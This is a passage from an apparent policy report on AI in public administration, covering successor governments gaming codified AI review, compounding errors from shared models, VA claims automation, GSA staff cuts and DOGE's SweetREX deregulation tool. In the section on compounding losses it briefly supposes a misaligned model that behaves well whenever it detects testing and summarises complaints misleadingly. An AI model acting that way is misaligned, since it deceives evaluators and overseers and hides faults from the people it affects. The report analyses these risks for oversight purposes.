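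### Successors who inherit the checks

Peterson worries that a later government could exploit checks that work well. The thresholds, exception rules and records that make a language model usable in an agency bound by law also create a stable boundary between actions that pass review and actions that the review flags. Peterson calls this boundary the "alignment surface", though the term does not refer to alignment in the AI safety sense. Even if the model does exactly what its designers intended, a later government can study the boundary from inside. It can draft a new eligibility rule, see whether the review flags it, and reword it until it passes. Each rule may look lawful, but together they remove the limits on the government's power.

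Peterson turns this into a formal model. Legislators and agencies first set up safeguards, an agency then decides how much of its work to put through the AI process, and a successor takes office. If the successor is an autocrat, he may break the rules openly, which succeeds in undermining democracy with probability *f*. He may also look for harmful actions that pass review, which succeeds with probability *q*:

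*q* = 1 − *e*^(−(*m* + *η* × *x* × *s*))

Here *x* is the scale of the AI process, and *s* is codification, meaning how standardised and repeatable its reviews are. The term *m* is the vulnerability that exists without such a process, and *η* measures how easily insiders can exploit it. The probability that at least one approach succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *f*) × (1 − *q*)

Codification lowers *f*, quickly at first and then more slowly, because clear rules and records expose open abuse. But *q* keeps rising, because the same rules and records make it easier to learn what will pass. The figures in this table are invented and use *x* = 0.8, *m* = 0.05 and *η* = 1.

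| Codification (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds (*f*) | Abuse that passes review succeeds (*q*) | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 12% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 36% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 54% | 58% |

Going from 0.1 to 0.5 makes democracy safer, but going on to 0.9 leaves it slightly less safe than at 0.1. If better safeguards halved *η*, the last figure would drop from 58% to 40%. Such safeguards include limits on how many drafts a political office can submit for review, separate staff for reviewing policies and carrying them out, and courts that can reverse an abuse quickly. Peterson does not recommend less auditing. In the model, records that help outsiders see what happened reduce the risk, while approval criteria that insiders can learn and reuse increase it.

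In this model, agencies under pressure to cut costs or delays put more work through the AI process. Because human reviewers have limited time, they must then settle more cases by standard rules, so *x* and *s* rise together. A temporary crisis can push a state into the dangerous range, and later governments may undo only part of the change because rebuilding the system is expensive.

The reversal can disappear if clearer rules also remove the ambiguities an autocrat would exploit, and do so fast enough. Peterson also expects the mechanism to be weaker where AI only advises, or where reviewers are independent of the officials who act. The result is still theoretical. One test would be whether more contested actions survive a change of government in agencies with more standardised AI review.

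### How the losses could compound

These mechanisms don't make an AI system more likely to be misaligned. They could make a misaligned system do more harm. Suppose a fault causes *w* wrong decisions a week in each agency, *n* agencies use the system, and the government takes *d* weeks to detect the fault and another *r* weeks to repair it. The number of wrong decisions is then:

*w* × *n* × (*d* + *r*)

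If a system makes ten wrong decisions a week in one agency, and the fault takes eight weeks to detect and four to repair, 120 people receive a wrong decision. If five agencies use the system and both delays are five times as long, 3,000 people do, or 25 times as many. The losses compound because the increase in agencies multiplies the increase in delay. The same calculation also applies to an ordinary bug, however, so it matters whether each part of the argument requires misalignment.

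Automated complaint handling could delay the detection of systematic errors. Suppose a benefits system misreads irregular wages and wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 50 of whom complain. If human reviewers recognise the mistake in 60% of the complaints, they will reverse 30 decisions, and that many similar reversals should make somebody suspicious. A model that tends to misread wages in the same way might recognise the mistake in only 10% of the complaints and reverse five decisions, which would look like ordinary slips.

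For this to happen, the software that handles complaints must miss the same errors as the software that makes decisions. People must also lack a practical alternative, such as a tribunal or an ombudsman who reads the original papers. Under those conditions, a faulty model is enough to cause the problem, even if it isn't misaligned. A misaligned model could be worse if complaints threatened its goals, because it might summarise them misleadingly, but that is a further assumption.

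In the model by Lupia and McCubbins, legislators can believe an informant more often when a third party is likely to expose a lie. If the same software produces both the agency's report and the digest of complaints, a legislator who appears to have two sources has only one. Independent software could instead strengthen oversight. A system that grouped the 50 complaints by cause might find the wage error sooner than ten reviewers who each saw five of them.

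When agencies share a model, a flaw in it can affect all of them. Suppose a million people each apply to three agencies, and each agency wrongly refuses 5% of claims. If the errors are independent, about 125 people will be wrongly refused by all three. If the agencies share a model that makes an error whenever a person's file has a certain feature, the number could approach 50,000. Each agency's error rate is 5% in both cases, so separate accuracy reports would not reveal the difference.

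The errors overlap this much only if the same feature matters to every agency, and differences in rules, forms and records would reduce the overlap. Buying from several suppliers may help less than hoped. Peterson points out that deployments often share training data, tools and tests, and that an attack found on one developer's model sometimes works on another's. Agencies' systems may also affect each other. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses imagined scenarios in electricity supply and social welfare to explore harms that nobody could predict from any one system's behaviour.

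A single faulty model can cause simultaneous errors across the agencies that use it. If the fault is misalignment, testing may not find it. A program that averages wages over the wrong period will also do so during a test, but a model with a goal of its own might behave well whenever it detected that it was being tested. It could then pass the tests of every agency that planned to use it.

Dependence on AI lengthens the time to repair, even if the model isn't faulty. Before restricting a model, a legislature must consider what would happen to benefit payments when the restriction took effect. The disruption would be modest if the agency has kept enough caseworkers or can switch suppliers. Otherwise, payments might stop, and ministers will oppose the restriction even if nobody has threatened them. Schmitz and Bryson note that a supplier could also go bankrupt, lose interest in the product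 or use the government's dependence to blackmail it.

Such dependence is less certain to protect AI companies from regulation in general. Kulveit and colleagues observe that these companies have commercial reasons to oppose some AI rules, and a large government contract might give their objections more weight. But governments already regulate banks, power companies and arms manufacturers that they could hardly do without. Dependence makes regulation harder, but less so if the state has kept an alternative.

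Much of the loss of political control could therefore happen without any misaligned model. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society as a whole could likewise drift away from human interests even if every AI system followed its instructions. Better alignment techniques would reduce the harm from misaligned systems, but would not bring back the officials or routes of appeal that automation removed.

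### Whether AI could give legislators more control

A fair assessment compares automated administration with existing bureaucracies rather than ideal ones. A claimant today may receive a form letter that cites an obscure rule and doesn't tell her what evidence was missing. Officials have careers, convictions and a preference for easy work, and can't always accurately report the reasons for their decisions. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could make American government easier to understand than it is now.

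Caputo describes a "capability-accountability trap". New technologies create problems that only expert agencies can handle, and the more expert an agency becomes, the less courts, Congress and the public can understand it. American law has responded three times since 1887, and each response added procedures that made government more complicated. A recent revision of the limit on fine particles in the air changed one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and had a 200-page preamble.

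The proposed fourth settlement would use AI to reduce the effort that oversight takes. A congressional aide could ask a system which assumptions drive an agency's cost estimate, and how the conclusion would change if the agency valued future harm differently. The system could also alert her when a new rule stretches the agency's powers. Legislators could then do more police-patrol oversight and would depend less on complaints.

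Agencies would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier" that records what each AI system is for, how they tested it and how it has changed. They would give notice of any update that significantly changed decisions. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had audited the system properly, though a challenger could still prove a specific flaw.

Caputo also sees an advantage in shared systems, because a court-ordered change to an algorithm reaches every case, while correcting one caseworker leaves thousands of others working as before. In the formula above, sharing a system raises *n* and can reduce *r*. If five agencies share a system that only one used before, the number of wrong decisions falls only if the total delay drops to less than a fifth of what it was, and a quick repair can't achieve that if nobody detects the fault.

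The proposal depends on the cost of checking. Caputo expects checking work to cost less than producing it, and accepts that the plan fails unless the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what it covers. Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of checking to fall very little, because it depends on human time. Each view may be right for different kinds of work. An auditor can test a system on thousands of similar benefit claims and reuse the test next year, but somebody still has to read a claim with unusual facts.

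Caputo is most optimistic about using AI for high-volume decisions under fixed criteria, and least optimistic about using it to resolve conflicts of values, such as how to weigh privacy against security. In such conflicts, an AI system can make a political choice appear neutral, a risk Caputo calls "values laundering". Caputo proposes that AI set out the options and that people with democratic authority choose among them. This argument supports automating some casework but offers little support for automating political functions.

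Schmitz and Bryson also reject the idea that AI must weaken accountability. They attribute "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility disappears, to the design of institutions and technology. An agency can avoid them if it keeps clear lines of human responsibility, lets staff verify that the system is working, and uses AI only where it harms neither the agency's legitimacy nor its long-term stability. This is a convincing argument that the loss of accountability isn't inevitable, but it is less reassuring when an agency bought the software to save money, since all of these protections take staff time.

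Supporters of AI in government also argue that it could follow instructions more faithfully than people do. In practice, those instructions will usually come from the agency and the minister above it, not from the legislature, which passes the statute but does not configure the software. If a minister departs from the statute, officials who know the law may object, while a system that follows the minister's instructions will carry out the departure in every case. A system that obeys the executive perfectly could therefore leave the legislature with less control than it has over a reluctant bureaucracy. The risk is smaller where a parliament can dismiss the government, provided it learns of the departure in time.

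In the United States, the Supreme Court has made the difference more important. Caputo reports that the Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended Congress's ability to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. A president who can dismiss an agency's head can more easily influence what the agency's AI systems are told to do.

Good records would help Congress only if it could obtain and trust them. Caputo warns that a language model can give a plausible explanation that does not reflect what produced its decision, and that an agency could design its public explanations to favour the result it wants. Congress would therefore need its own tools, which the Government Accountability Office or another congressional support agency could run. Even then, Caputo concedes, AI can't make legislators supervise an agency if they would rather let it make unpopular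 decisions and take the blame.

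## Official records: AI in benefits and casework, and the savings claimed

Congress already obtains one record of how agencies use AI. A statute, an executive order and a White House memorandum require federal agencies, with limited exceptions, to list their AI uses every year, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, combines the lists in a public inventory. To find out whether agencies adopted these uses because they were short of money or staff, one has to compare the inventory with budgets, staffing figures and the findings of official watchdogs.

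### What agencies reported for 2025

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, but published accounts give different growth rates. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% across 56 agencies, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69% across 41. The rates differ because Government Executive starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, whereas Brookings' percentages imply a starting total of about 2,130.

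Part of the growth comes from a change in reporting. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, but its spokeswoman said the agency had changed what it reported, with no major change in what it used, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the rise would be about 50%, based on the Brookings figures.

The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any AI introduced by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Of the projects whose stage agencies disclosed, nearly 60% were in a pilot or an earlier stage. The number of entries is also a poor guide to scale, since one may be a tool that a single office is testing, while another may prepare the evidence for hundreds of thousands of disability claims.

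### Who makes the decision

Agencies labeled 445 uses, or 12.3% of the total, as "high-impact", which is the nearest the inventory comes to a list of automated decisions. The label covers AI that serves as "the principal basis" for an outcome. The Biden administration's wider version covered uses that "control or significantly influence" an outcome.

The difference matters when an official decides a case after reading a summary that software wrote. The agency can call the official's judgement the principal basis for the decision, even though the official may never see what the summary left out. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024 and downgraded in 2025. Agencies justified more than half of these downgrades by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. They kept the label on 85% of the risky uses that could be matched between the two years. Sorelle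 Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. Her test would cover more harmless tools, but agencies would find it harder to argue that a tool falls outside it.

Agencies must also describe how they test and monitor high-impact systems, and how people can appeal. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lack some of this information. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from the same data, finds that for each required safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies stated nothing. A system with a blank field may still have an appeal process, but a legislator who wants to know must ask the agency. Lupia and McCubbins describe this situation, in which the best-informed party may prefer to keep quiet.

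Reports on individual systems show more clearly who makes decisions, and most describe AI that helps officials. At Medicare, about 250 models search 4 to 5 million claims each day for suspicious bills, far more than its roughly 500 fraud investigators could read. Investigators and lawyers then spend hours on the riskiest cases, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies*. The Social Security Administration reported only 17 AI uses that support service delivery and benefits processing, about half of its list.

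In Kansas, software comes closer to making the decisions. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that the state's labour department nearly collapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic, when daily calls rose from 15,000 to 1.5 million and its 1970s computer system worked only 65% of the time. The replacement settles some claims automatically and leaves those that need judgement to staff. Given the overload and the obsolete equipment, cutting the wage bill was hardly the main reason for the change. The effect on claimants depends greatly on whether such software can refuse claims or only approve them.

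### Staff cuts that came before the software

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys supplies and manages buildings for the rest of the government. Its *Federal EOA Playbook* (2026), a handbook on eliminating, optimising and automating work, praises agencies for "right-sizing their workforces" and tells them to tackle the workload that remains. On this unusually frank account, agencies cut staff first and then looked for ways to cope, rather than cutting staff because AI had made them unnecessary.

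This supports the claim that shortages lead to automation, but the shortage was a political choice. The handbook presents the cuts as the president's mandate and cites five of his executive orders. MeriTalk's *GSA Unveils Elimination, Optimization, and Automation Handbook* reports that 434,329 people have left federal employment since 20 January 2025, not subtracting new hires. Rising wages and ageing populations, which Baumol and Reuters emphasise, would squeeze agencies much more gradually.

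GSA's handbook sets a target of saving a million work hours over fiscal years 2026 and 2027 together, counting work that the agency abolishes or simplifies as well as work that it automates. Spread over two years, that is about 240 full-time jobs. Ruehl (2026) gives a larger figure in the opinion piece *Ready or Not, AI Government Is Already Here*, saying that GSA would automate a million work hours a year after losing nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024.

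Deputy Administrator Michael Lynch told a conference in April 2026 that GSA had identified about 400,000 of these hours. In Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks 'million hours challenge,' scaling agency AI efforts* (2026), he says the aim is to move people to more valuable work, "not replace people", and that this helps with the agency's "workforce challenges". FedManager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use as It Touts 900,000 Hours* reports that he later put the total at about 900,000 hours, with some 400,000 from automation and the rest from process improvements that employees had suggested. GSA cautions that some of its earlier estimates are unaudited and were made before the projects began.

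GSA's finance office stopped hiring for two years from 2018, and the handbook says the freeze gave employees "an added incentive" to automate manual work. Staff fell from 450 to 343 through departures and abolished vacancies. Over the same period, the share of funds certified on time rose from 87.7% to 95.9%, and employees' survey scores improved. These figures are evidence that a smaller office can do better work, though they are GSA's own and the work was bookkeeping, where mistakes tend to show up when the accounts don't balance.

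Software accounts for only part of that reduction. *CAP Goal 6 Case Study* (2019), an official account of the same finance office over a longer period, attributes a fall from 905 to 535 staff partly to simpler processes and outsourcing.

GSA has since found that it cut too far in places. Current and former officials said that its buildings division needed significant hiring to recover from the previous year's cuts (Heckman, 2026, *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce*). In November, its procurement arm announced plans to hire 1,000 people, many at entry level (Robles, 2026, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*). This suggests that automation can be reversed, at least in an agency whose managers notice the loss soon enough. The emphasis on junior posts also partly addresses the concern of Catalini and colleagues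 that organisations will stop training future experts.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found 126 active AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, including voice bots that answer taxpayers' questions and models that help choose which returns to audit. It also found that the IRS had lost 63 employees who worked on AI through staff reductions, FedTech reports.

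The proposed 2027 budget would push the IRS further in the same direction. According to the website News Anyway, it would cut the agency's funding by $1.4 billion, to $9.8 billion, and set aside $1.2 billion for technology, including AI for tax enforcement. The agency had already lost 27% of its workforce in a year, and 40% of its IT staff, and had to move 1,500 IT and personnel staff to front-line taxpayer services for 120 days. Congress may not approve the proposal, and much of the technology money would go on ordinary modernisation. But an agency that loses its IT staff along with its auditors can't easily check what its new systems do, and will depend more on outside suppliers.

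Human supervision of AI can also become too expensive. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) also reports his view that AI agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role. He would let them run without a person only where the agency has a strong framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks, keeps a buffer zone between its systems and the outside world, and monitors the tools continuously.

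Rojas is responsible for IT and security, and did not mention benefit decisions. His conditions would limit the damage an AI agent could do to a network, but would do little for someone whose claim it had misread, because an agent can stay within its permissions and still get the income wrong. He also did not speak for the whole government. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping humans in the loop. Still, Rojas is an official who openly gave a shortage of resources as the reason to drop human review, which is only a theoretical incentive in the cost model above.

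### The veterans' claims system

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. The VA compensates veterans for injuries or illnesses connected to their service. In December 2021 it introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool that prepares claims for officials to decide.

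KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, describes the VA's automated claims tool, which handles only certain medical conditions. When a veteran files a claim for one of these, the software collects the medical and service records, searches them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary. It then determines whether the claim is ready for an official called a rater, and orders a medical examination if there isn't enough evidence. The rater uses the summary to decide how severe the condition is, how far it stems from military service and how much the VA will pay.

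The rater therefore makes the final decision, but the software has already influenced what the rater sees. In a 2025 case, the VA denied a veteran's asthma claim without giving the veteran an asthma examination. An appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between the automated summary and the veteran's service records, and sent the claim back. The law requires the VA to help veterans gather evidence, so a missing examination counts as an error even if the rater judged the available file correctly.

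The tool handled nearly 300,000 claims in 2023. By April 2026, it was handling 50,000 a month, and the VA plans to use it on 90% of all claims by the end of 2027.

FedTech reports that the VA's average processing time for claims fell from 141 days to 81, and that the backlog dropped below 100,000 for the first time since 2020. A disabled veteran with no other income gains a great deal from getting an answer two months earlier. The tool wasn't responsible for all of the improvement, because the VA also made staff work overtime, which News Anyway lists as one of the causes of the smaller backlog.

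Accuracy is harder to judge. At a House hearing in April 2026, Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, testified that errors were falling. She cited an accuracy rate of nearly 94%, the best in two years, though below the VA's target of 96%. That rate is based on counting each medical condition in a claim separately, and the rate for whole claims was only 83%.

Both figures can be right. If a claim counts as accurate only when the VA handled every condition correctly, and each condition independently has a 94% chance of being correct, then a claim with three conditions has a 0.94³, or 83%, chance of being accurate. The rate by condition is fairer for comparing offices, because a claim with ten conditions has ten chances to go wrong. The rate by claim matters more to a veteran. It implies that about one claim in six contains a mistake, though not every mistake changes the payment.

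The dispute over the tool itself is about errors in gathering evidence. Veterans who disagree with a decision can ask for a higher-level review, in which a more senior official looks at the claim again. In these reviews, the VA counted about 66,000 such errors in fiscal year 2021, just before it introduced the tool, and more than 329,000 in fiscal year 2026.

The VA's press secretary told The Beam that there was no evidence that the tool caused errors. He said the VA was finding more errors because requests for this kind of review had quadrupled since 2020. That would explain most of the increase, since four times as many reviews at the same error rate would turn 66,000 errors into about 264,000. The growth in requests does not explain why the share of decisions that reviewers sent back also rose, from about 23% to 35%. He did not address that rise when The Beam asked him about it.

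The higher share doesn't prove that the software was at fault either, because the VA's published figures don't separate automated errors from human ones. During the same years, the department faced an influx of claims and then lost many of its examiners, and either could have led to rushed work. Since the VA introduced the tool gradually across offices and conditions, it could learn more by comparing similar claims that did and did not go through the tool. The VA also records these errors only when a veteran challenges the decision, so its count leaves out claims that nobody appealed.

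Until someone makes that comparison, the best evidence against the tool comes from people who have looked at the files. Employees in Chicago, Louisville and Puerto Rico told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the software often misses details and fails to extract critical evidence. In April 2026, the VA's inspector general reported that 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters had omitted favourable findings and contained incomplete summaries of the evidence, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Such omissions weaken recourse, because a veteran who doesn't know that the VA has already accepted part of her case may waste an appeal on proving it again, or give up.

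In July 2026, Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for technology, said that the VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, which made it harder to keep a human in the loop. She said that examiners felt like an "unpaid software tester" and that the VA punished them for missing production targets while giving them unreliable tools. Robert Orifici, a senior VA technology official, replied that a trained employee decides every disability claim. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Tom Barrett, also wanted a guarantee that a human would always decide. But he gave more weight to the problems with the old process, which forces veterans to track down their own files and carry documents between offices (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Technology Modernization Chairman Tom Barrett Pushes for Efficiency and Continued Modernization*).

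Budzinski and Orifici could both be right, because a trained employee may decide every claim and still have too little time to check the material behind the summary. Huang and colleagues also describe an incentive to check less, and a rater with a production target has that incentive.

Saving money may not have been the VA's main reason for automating at first. When it introduced the tool, three years before the 2025 staff cuts, its main problem was long waiting times. Cost became a more open motive later. The 2027 budget proposal includes $130 million for AI and automation in claims processing, and News Anyway quotes the White House as saying that the technology will end "the costly practice of relying on surge staffing". The tool, which the VA first used to help overworked staff, could therefore become a reason to keep staff numbers low.

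The episode is partly encouraging as a test of legislative control. Veterans appealed, employees complained to Congress, an inspector general investigated and two House hearings followed, which is how fire-alarm oversight is supposed to work. Journalists added to the pressure. In August, *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reported on veterans left without benefits by denials, inaccurate decisions and slow appeals.

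Legislators still could not establish whether the tool caused the errors, because the VA had not published the necessary figures. *GAO Urges VA to Complete Disability Claims Modernization Efforts* (Jamison, 2026) reports that GAO had found the VA's main claims system lacked measurable performance goals, which limits the department's ability to assess its own modernisation. The warnings about errors also depended on employees who knew the original files well enough to notice what the summaries left out. If the tool reaches 90% of claims and the number of examiners keeps falling, fewer people will be able to give such warnings.

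### Time saved and money saved

Agencies usually measure the benefits of AI in hours saved. More than 95,000 people at the VA use its internal chatbot and report that it saves them each two or three hours a week. If those reports are accurate, the chatbot saves between 190,000 and 285,000 hours a week, equivalent to between 4,750 and 7,125 full-time jobs at 40 hours a week. A State Department official estimates that the department's own chatbot saves its users about two hours.

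A finance ministry could not collect that sum, because two hours spread across someone's week do not remove a salary from the budget. The employee may spend them on better work, more email or correcting the chatbot's mistakes. The estimates are also self-reported. To find out whether it produces more, a department would have to compare the output of staff who have the chatbot with that of similar staff who don't, and count the time colleagues spend checking the results. Without that comparison, such estimates are a weak basis for the kind of spending plan that Parker describes in Britain.

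Claims of savings are more credible for fraud detection, because Medicare keeps the money when it stops a payment. Medicare officials say that fraud prevention returned $14 for every $1 spent in fiscal year 2024. That figure covers the whole programme, including its investigators and lawyers, so it doesn't show how much the models contributed. It also leaves out the cost to doctors and patients when a model flags a legitimate bill.

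The largest savings GSA reports are on the price of software. Through its OneGov programme, it has negotiated more than two dozen discounted deals with suppliers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Lynch put the savings at more than $1 billion in April 2026, and by August the figure had passed $1.6 billion, according to *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026). An agency can get a large discount on a chatbot without saving anything on casework, and the discount would count as a saving even if the agency didn't need the product.

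Discounts also affect an agency's decision to delegate work to AI. Some of the first deals were short, though GSA has agreed to extend several. Suppose a benefits office pays almost nothing for a system in its first year and lets twenty caseworkers leave. If the supplier then triples the price, the office must compare the new price with the cost of recruiting and training twenty people, and will probably pay. Schmitz and Bryson's warning about dependence on suppliers applies here. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully operational AI uses for which agencies gave details. GSA is in a stronger position than a single office because it bargains for the whole government and can make suppliers compete. That advantage will last only as long as agencies can move their work between suppliers' systems.

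### Automation that helps claimants

Software can find people who are entitled to money and pay them, although critics of administrative automation tend to write about people whom the state wrongly refused or accused. Ruehl reports that Estonia's digital platform often delivers benefits such as parental support without an application. The people who gain most are likely to be those who would have struggled with the form or never heard of the benefit.

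The Kansas system also helps people who need money quickly. About 90% of those who seek help can now get it online at any hour, and new employees need two weeks of training instead of eight. Even the VA's tool does some of the work Barrett complained of, by collecting records that veterans would otherwise have to track down themselves.

Automatic payment works best when the state already holds the facts that determine entitlement, such as a birth. It would be less reliable for a cleaner whose wages change every week, or for a veteran who must prove that an old injury is getting worse. It also makes errors harder to see when a missing record causes the software to overlook a family, because the family doesn't get a refusal letter that it could appeal and may never learn that the benefit exists. An agency can reduce this risk by keeping the ordinary application open to anyone the software misses.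 It can also let the software approve claims on its own but send every possible refusal to an official.

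## Official records and reporting: AI in drafting rules, laws and policy advice

Governments use AI in casework, such as benefits decisions, which applies existing rules. They have also begun to use it in making rules and advising ministers on them, which are political functions. Evidence on this newer use is more limited than on casework, and much of it comes from leaked presentations, press releases and departments' evaluations of their own tools.

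### How a draft can settle a political question

Software can influence a political choice without any formal power to make it. For example, a language model could draft the briefing, the new regulation and the summary of public comments for a minister who wants to spend less on housing benefit.

1. **The options.** The briefing offers a lower rate, a stricter test of need and shorter awards. It leaves out a limit on rents, which would cost landlords money instead of tenants. The minister chooses freely, but only among options that hurt tenants.
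2. **The default wording.** The draft regulation says that officials "may" extend a deadline for a claimant in hospital. "Must" would give the claimant a right. If nobody notices the word, "may" becomes law.
3. **The grouping of objections.** The summary combines several complaints under one heading, and the heading suggests a remedy that answers only the most common one.
4. **What reaches the minister.** She has ten minutes and reads two pages. Anything left out of them has to reach her some other way.

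Human drafters make the same four choices. Delegating them to software matters most when the official who approves the draft hasn't read enough of the underlying material to notice that a choice was made.

### Selecting rules to repeal

In July 2025, the Washington Post reported that DOGE had built an AI tool to help abolish half of all federal regulations. DOGE wanted the tool to have analysed about 200,000 rules by January 2026 and identified those that the law no longer required, which DOGE estimated at about 100,000. The aim was to reduce government spending and compliance burdens, according to the radio station WJBC. Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations* reported that agencies had until September 2025 to finish their lists of rules to eliminate.

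Geek News Central's *DOGE Has Built an AI Tool* (2025) repeats two claims from DOGE's presentation, that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had used the tool to make "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used it to write "100% of deregulations". HUD employees gave the Post a lower figure of hundreds of lines of regulations, perhaps more than 1,000.

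FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports on a presentation that became public in 2026. The presentation describes SweetREX, a tool named after the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet, which would analyse every HUD regulation and recommend keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision.

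DOGE programmed SweetREX to look for rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited business innovation or used race-based classifications, among other criteria, according to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026). Whoever sets these criteria makes much of the political decision about which rules to target before anyone reads a recommendation. For example, a ban on discrimination in mortgage lending may well cost lenders money, but none of the reported criteria covers the benefit to borrowers who would otherwise be refused a loan.

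Staff had the final decision, but their instructions also made elimination "the default case". An employee who agreed with a deletion could move on, while one who disagreed had to write a rationale in a spreadsheet. If an official wanted HUD to keep a third of the 1,083 sections and needed 20 minutes to explain each objection, the writing would take about 120 hours, or three weeks of full-time work. Agreeing to delete those sections would take almost no time.

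An agency normally has to invite public comments before it makes or repeals a rule. DOGE also proposed to use SweetREX for this stage, and estimated that reviewing more than 100,000 comments would take 2.4 hours instead of 36. If the 36 hours are working hours, they allow about 1.3 seconds per comment, which is plausible only if nearly all the comments are copies of a few form letters. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the process often took weeks, even for rules that the department wanted to issue quickly. A more important issue than the time is that the same software would recommend a repeal and summarise the objections to it, so a legislator would have only one source for both.

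The instructions describe the goal as removing provisions that go beyond what Congress legislated. Repealing such a provision would bring the agency back to the statute, so DOGE could argue that it was defending Congress. Identifying these provisions, however, requires a judgement about what the statute allows. The criteria listed for the tool in the documents include *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that tells courts to make this judgement independently of the agency. The former official thought that a language model couldn't make reasoned judgements on such a broad ruling.

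The target date passed in January 2026, and it is unclear how many rules, if any, agencies repealed on the tool's advice. HUD did not tell FedScoop whether it had used SweetREX, and its AI inventory doesn't list the tool. The public learned of the instructions because Democracy Forward, a legal organisation, obtained them through freedom of information requests. Democracy Forward's *Administration is Violating Public’s Right to Know How AI is Being Used* announced a lawsuit against HUD and the State Department over similar unanswered requests.

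### Writing new rules

The Transportation Department plans to use AI to write regulations. In December 2025, a presenter showed more than 100 of its staff how a version of Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, ProPublica reported the following month. He took a topic from the audience, typed in some keywords and produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing that sets out a planned rule. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the text of the rule.

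The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said that the department didn't even need a very good rule, that "we want good enough" and that "we're flooding the zone". Staff would correct the model's mistakes, and one employee understood the presenter to mean that their job would be to "proofread this machine product".

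Proofreading would probably catch a false citation, but it is a poor way to catch an unsuitable requirement copied from older rules. Suppose Gemini drafts a rule on gas pipelines and proposes an inspection every five years because older rules did. A proofreader can confirm that the sentence is clear and that the cited statute exists. Whether the interval should be three years depends on how pipes fail, what inspections cost and how much risk people near a pipeline should bear, which the proofreader may never consider.

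The presenter reportedly called most of the text in the preambles to rules "word salad". An agency uses the preamble to explain why it chose a rule over the alternatives, and federal law requires it to reach its decision through reasoning. A model can write a fluent explanation for an interval that nobody chose. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that producing a lot of words does not amount to a high-quality decision, though she thought it made sense to try the tools with plenty of scepticism.

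The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office. The shortage makes automatic drafts more attractive and leaves fewer people to catch their flaws. In the reported remarks, however, Zerzan and the presenter justified the plan by the speed and volume of rulemaking and did not mention a lack of staff.

The department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule that was still unpublished in January 2026. We found no later report on the rule. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim that it was leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

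### Sorting consultation responses in Britain

British departments have given AI a narrower task and published much more about the results. Ministers consult the public before many policy changes, and officials have traditionally read the replies, listed the themes and counted them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT, is developing a tool called Consult to do most of this. DSIT's description from May 2025 sets out the steps:

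- A language model classifies each reply as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
- It lists the topics that come up in each batch of replies, then merges similar ones.
- It rewrites topics that express agreement or disagreement in neutral terms.
- It matches every reply to the topics on the final list.

Officials can add, edit or remove themes before the matching begins. DSIT says there is no process for appealing against Consult's output because the tool "makes no decisions". DSIT also acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about how departments can use AI while ensuring that all replies are properly read and considered.

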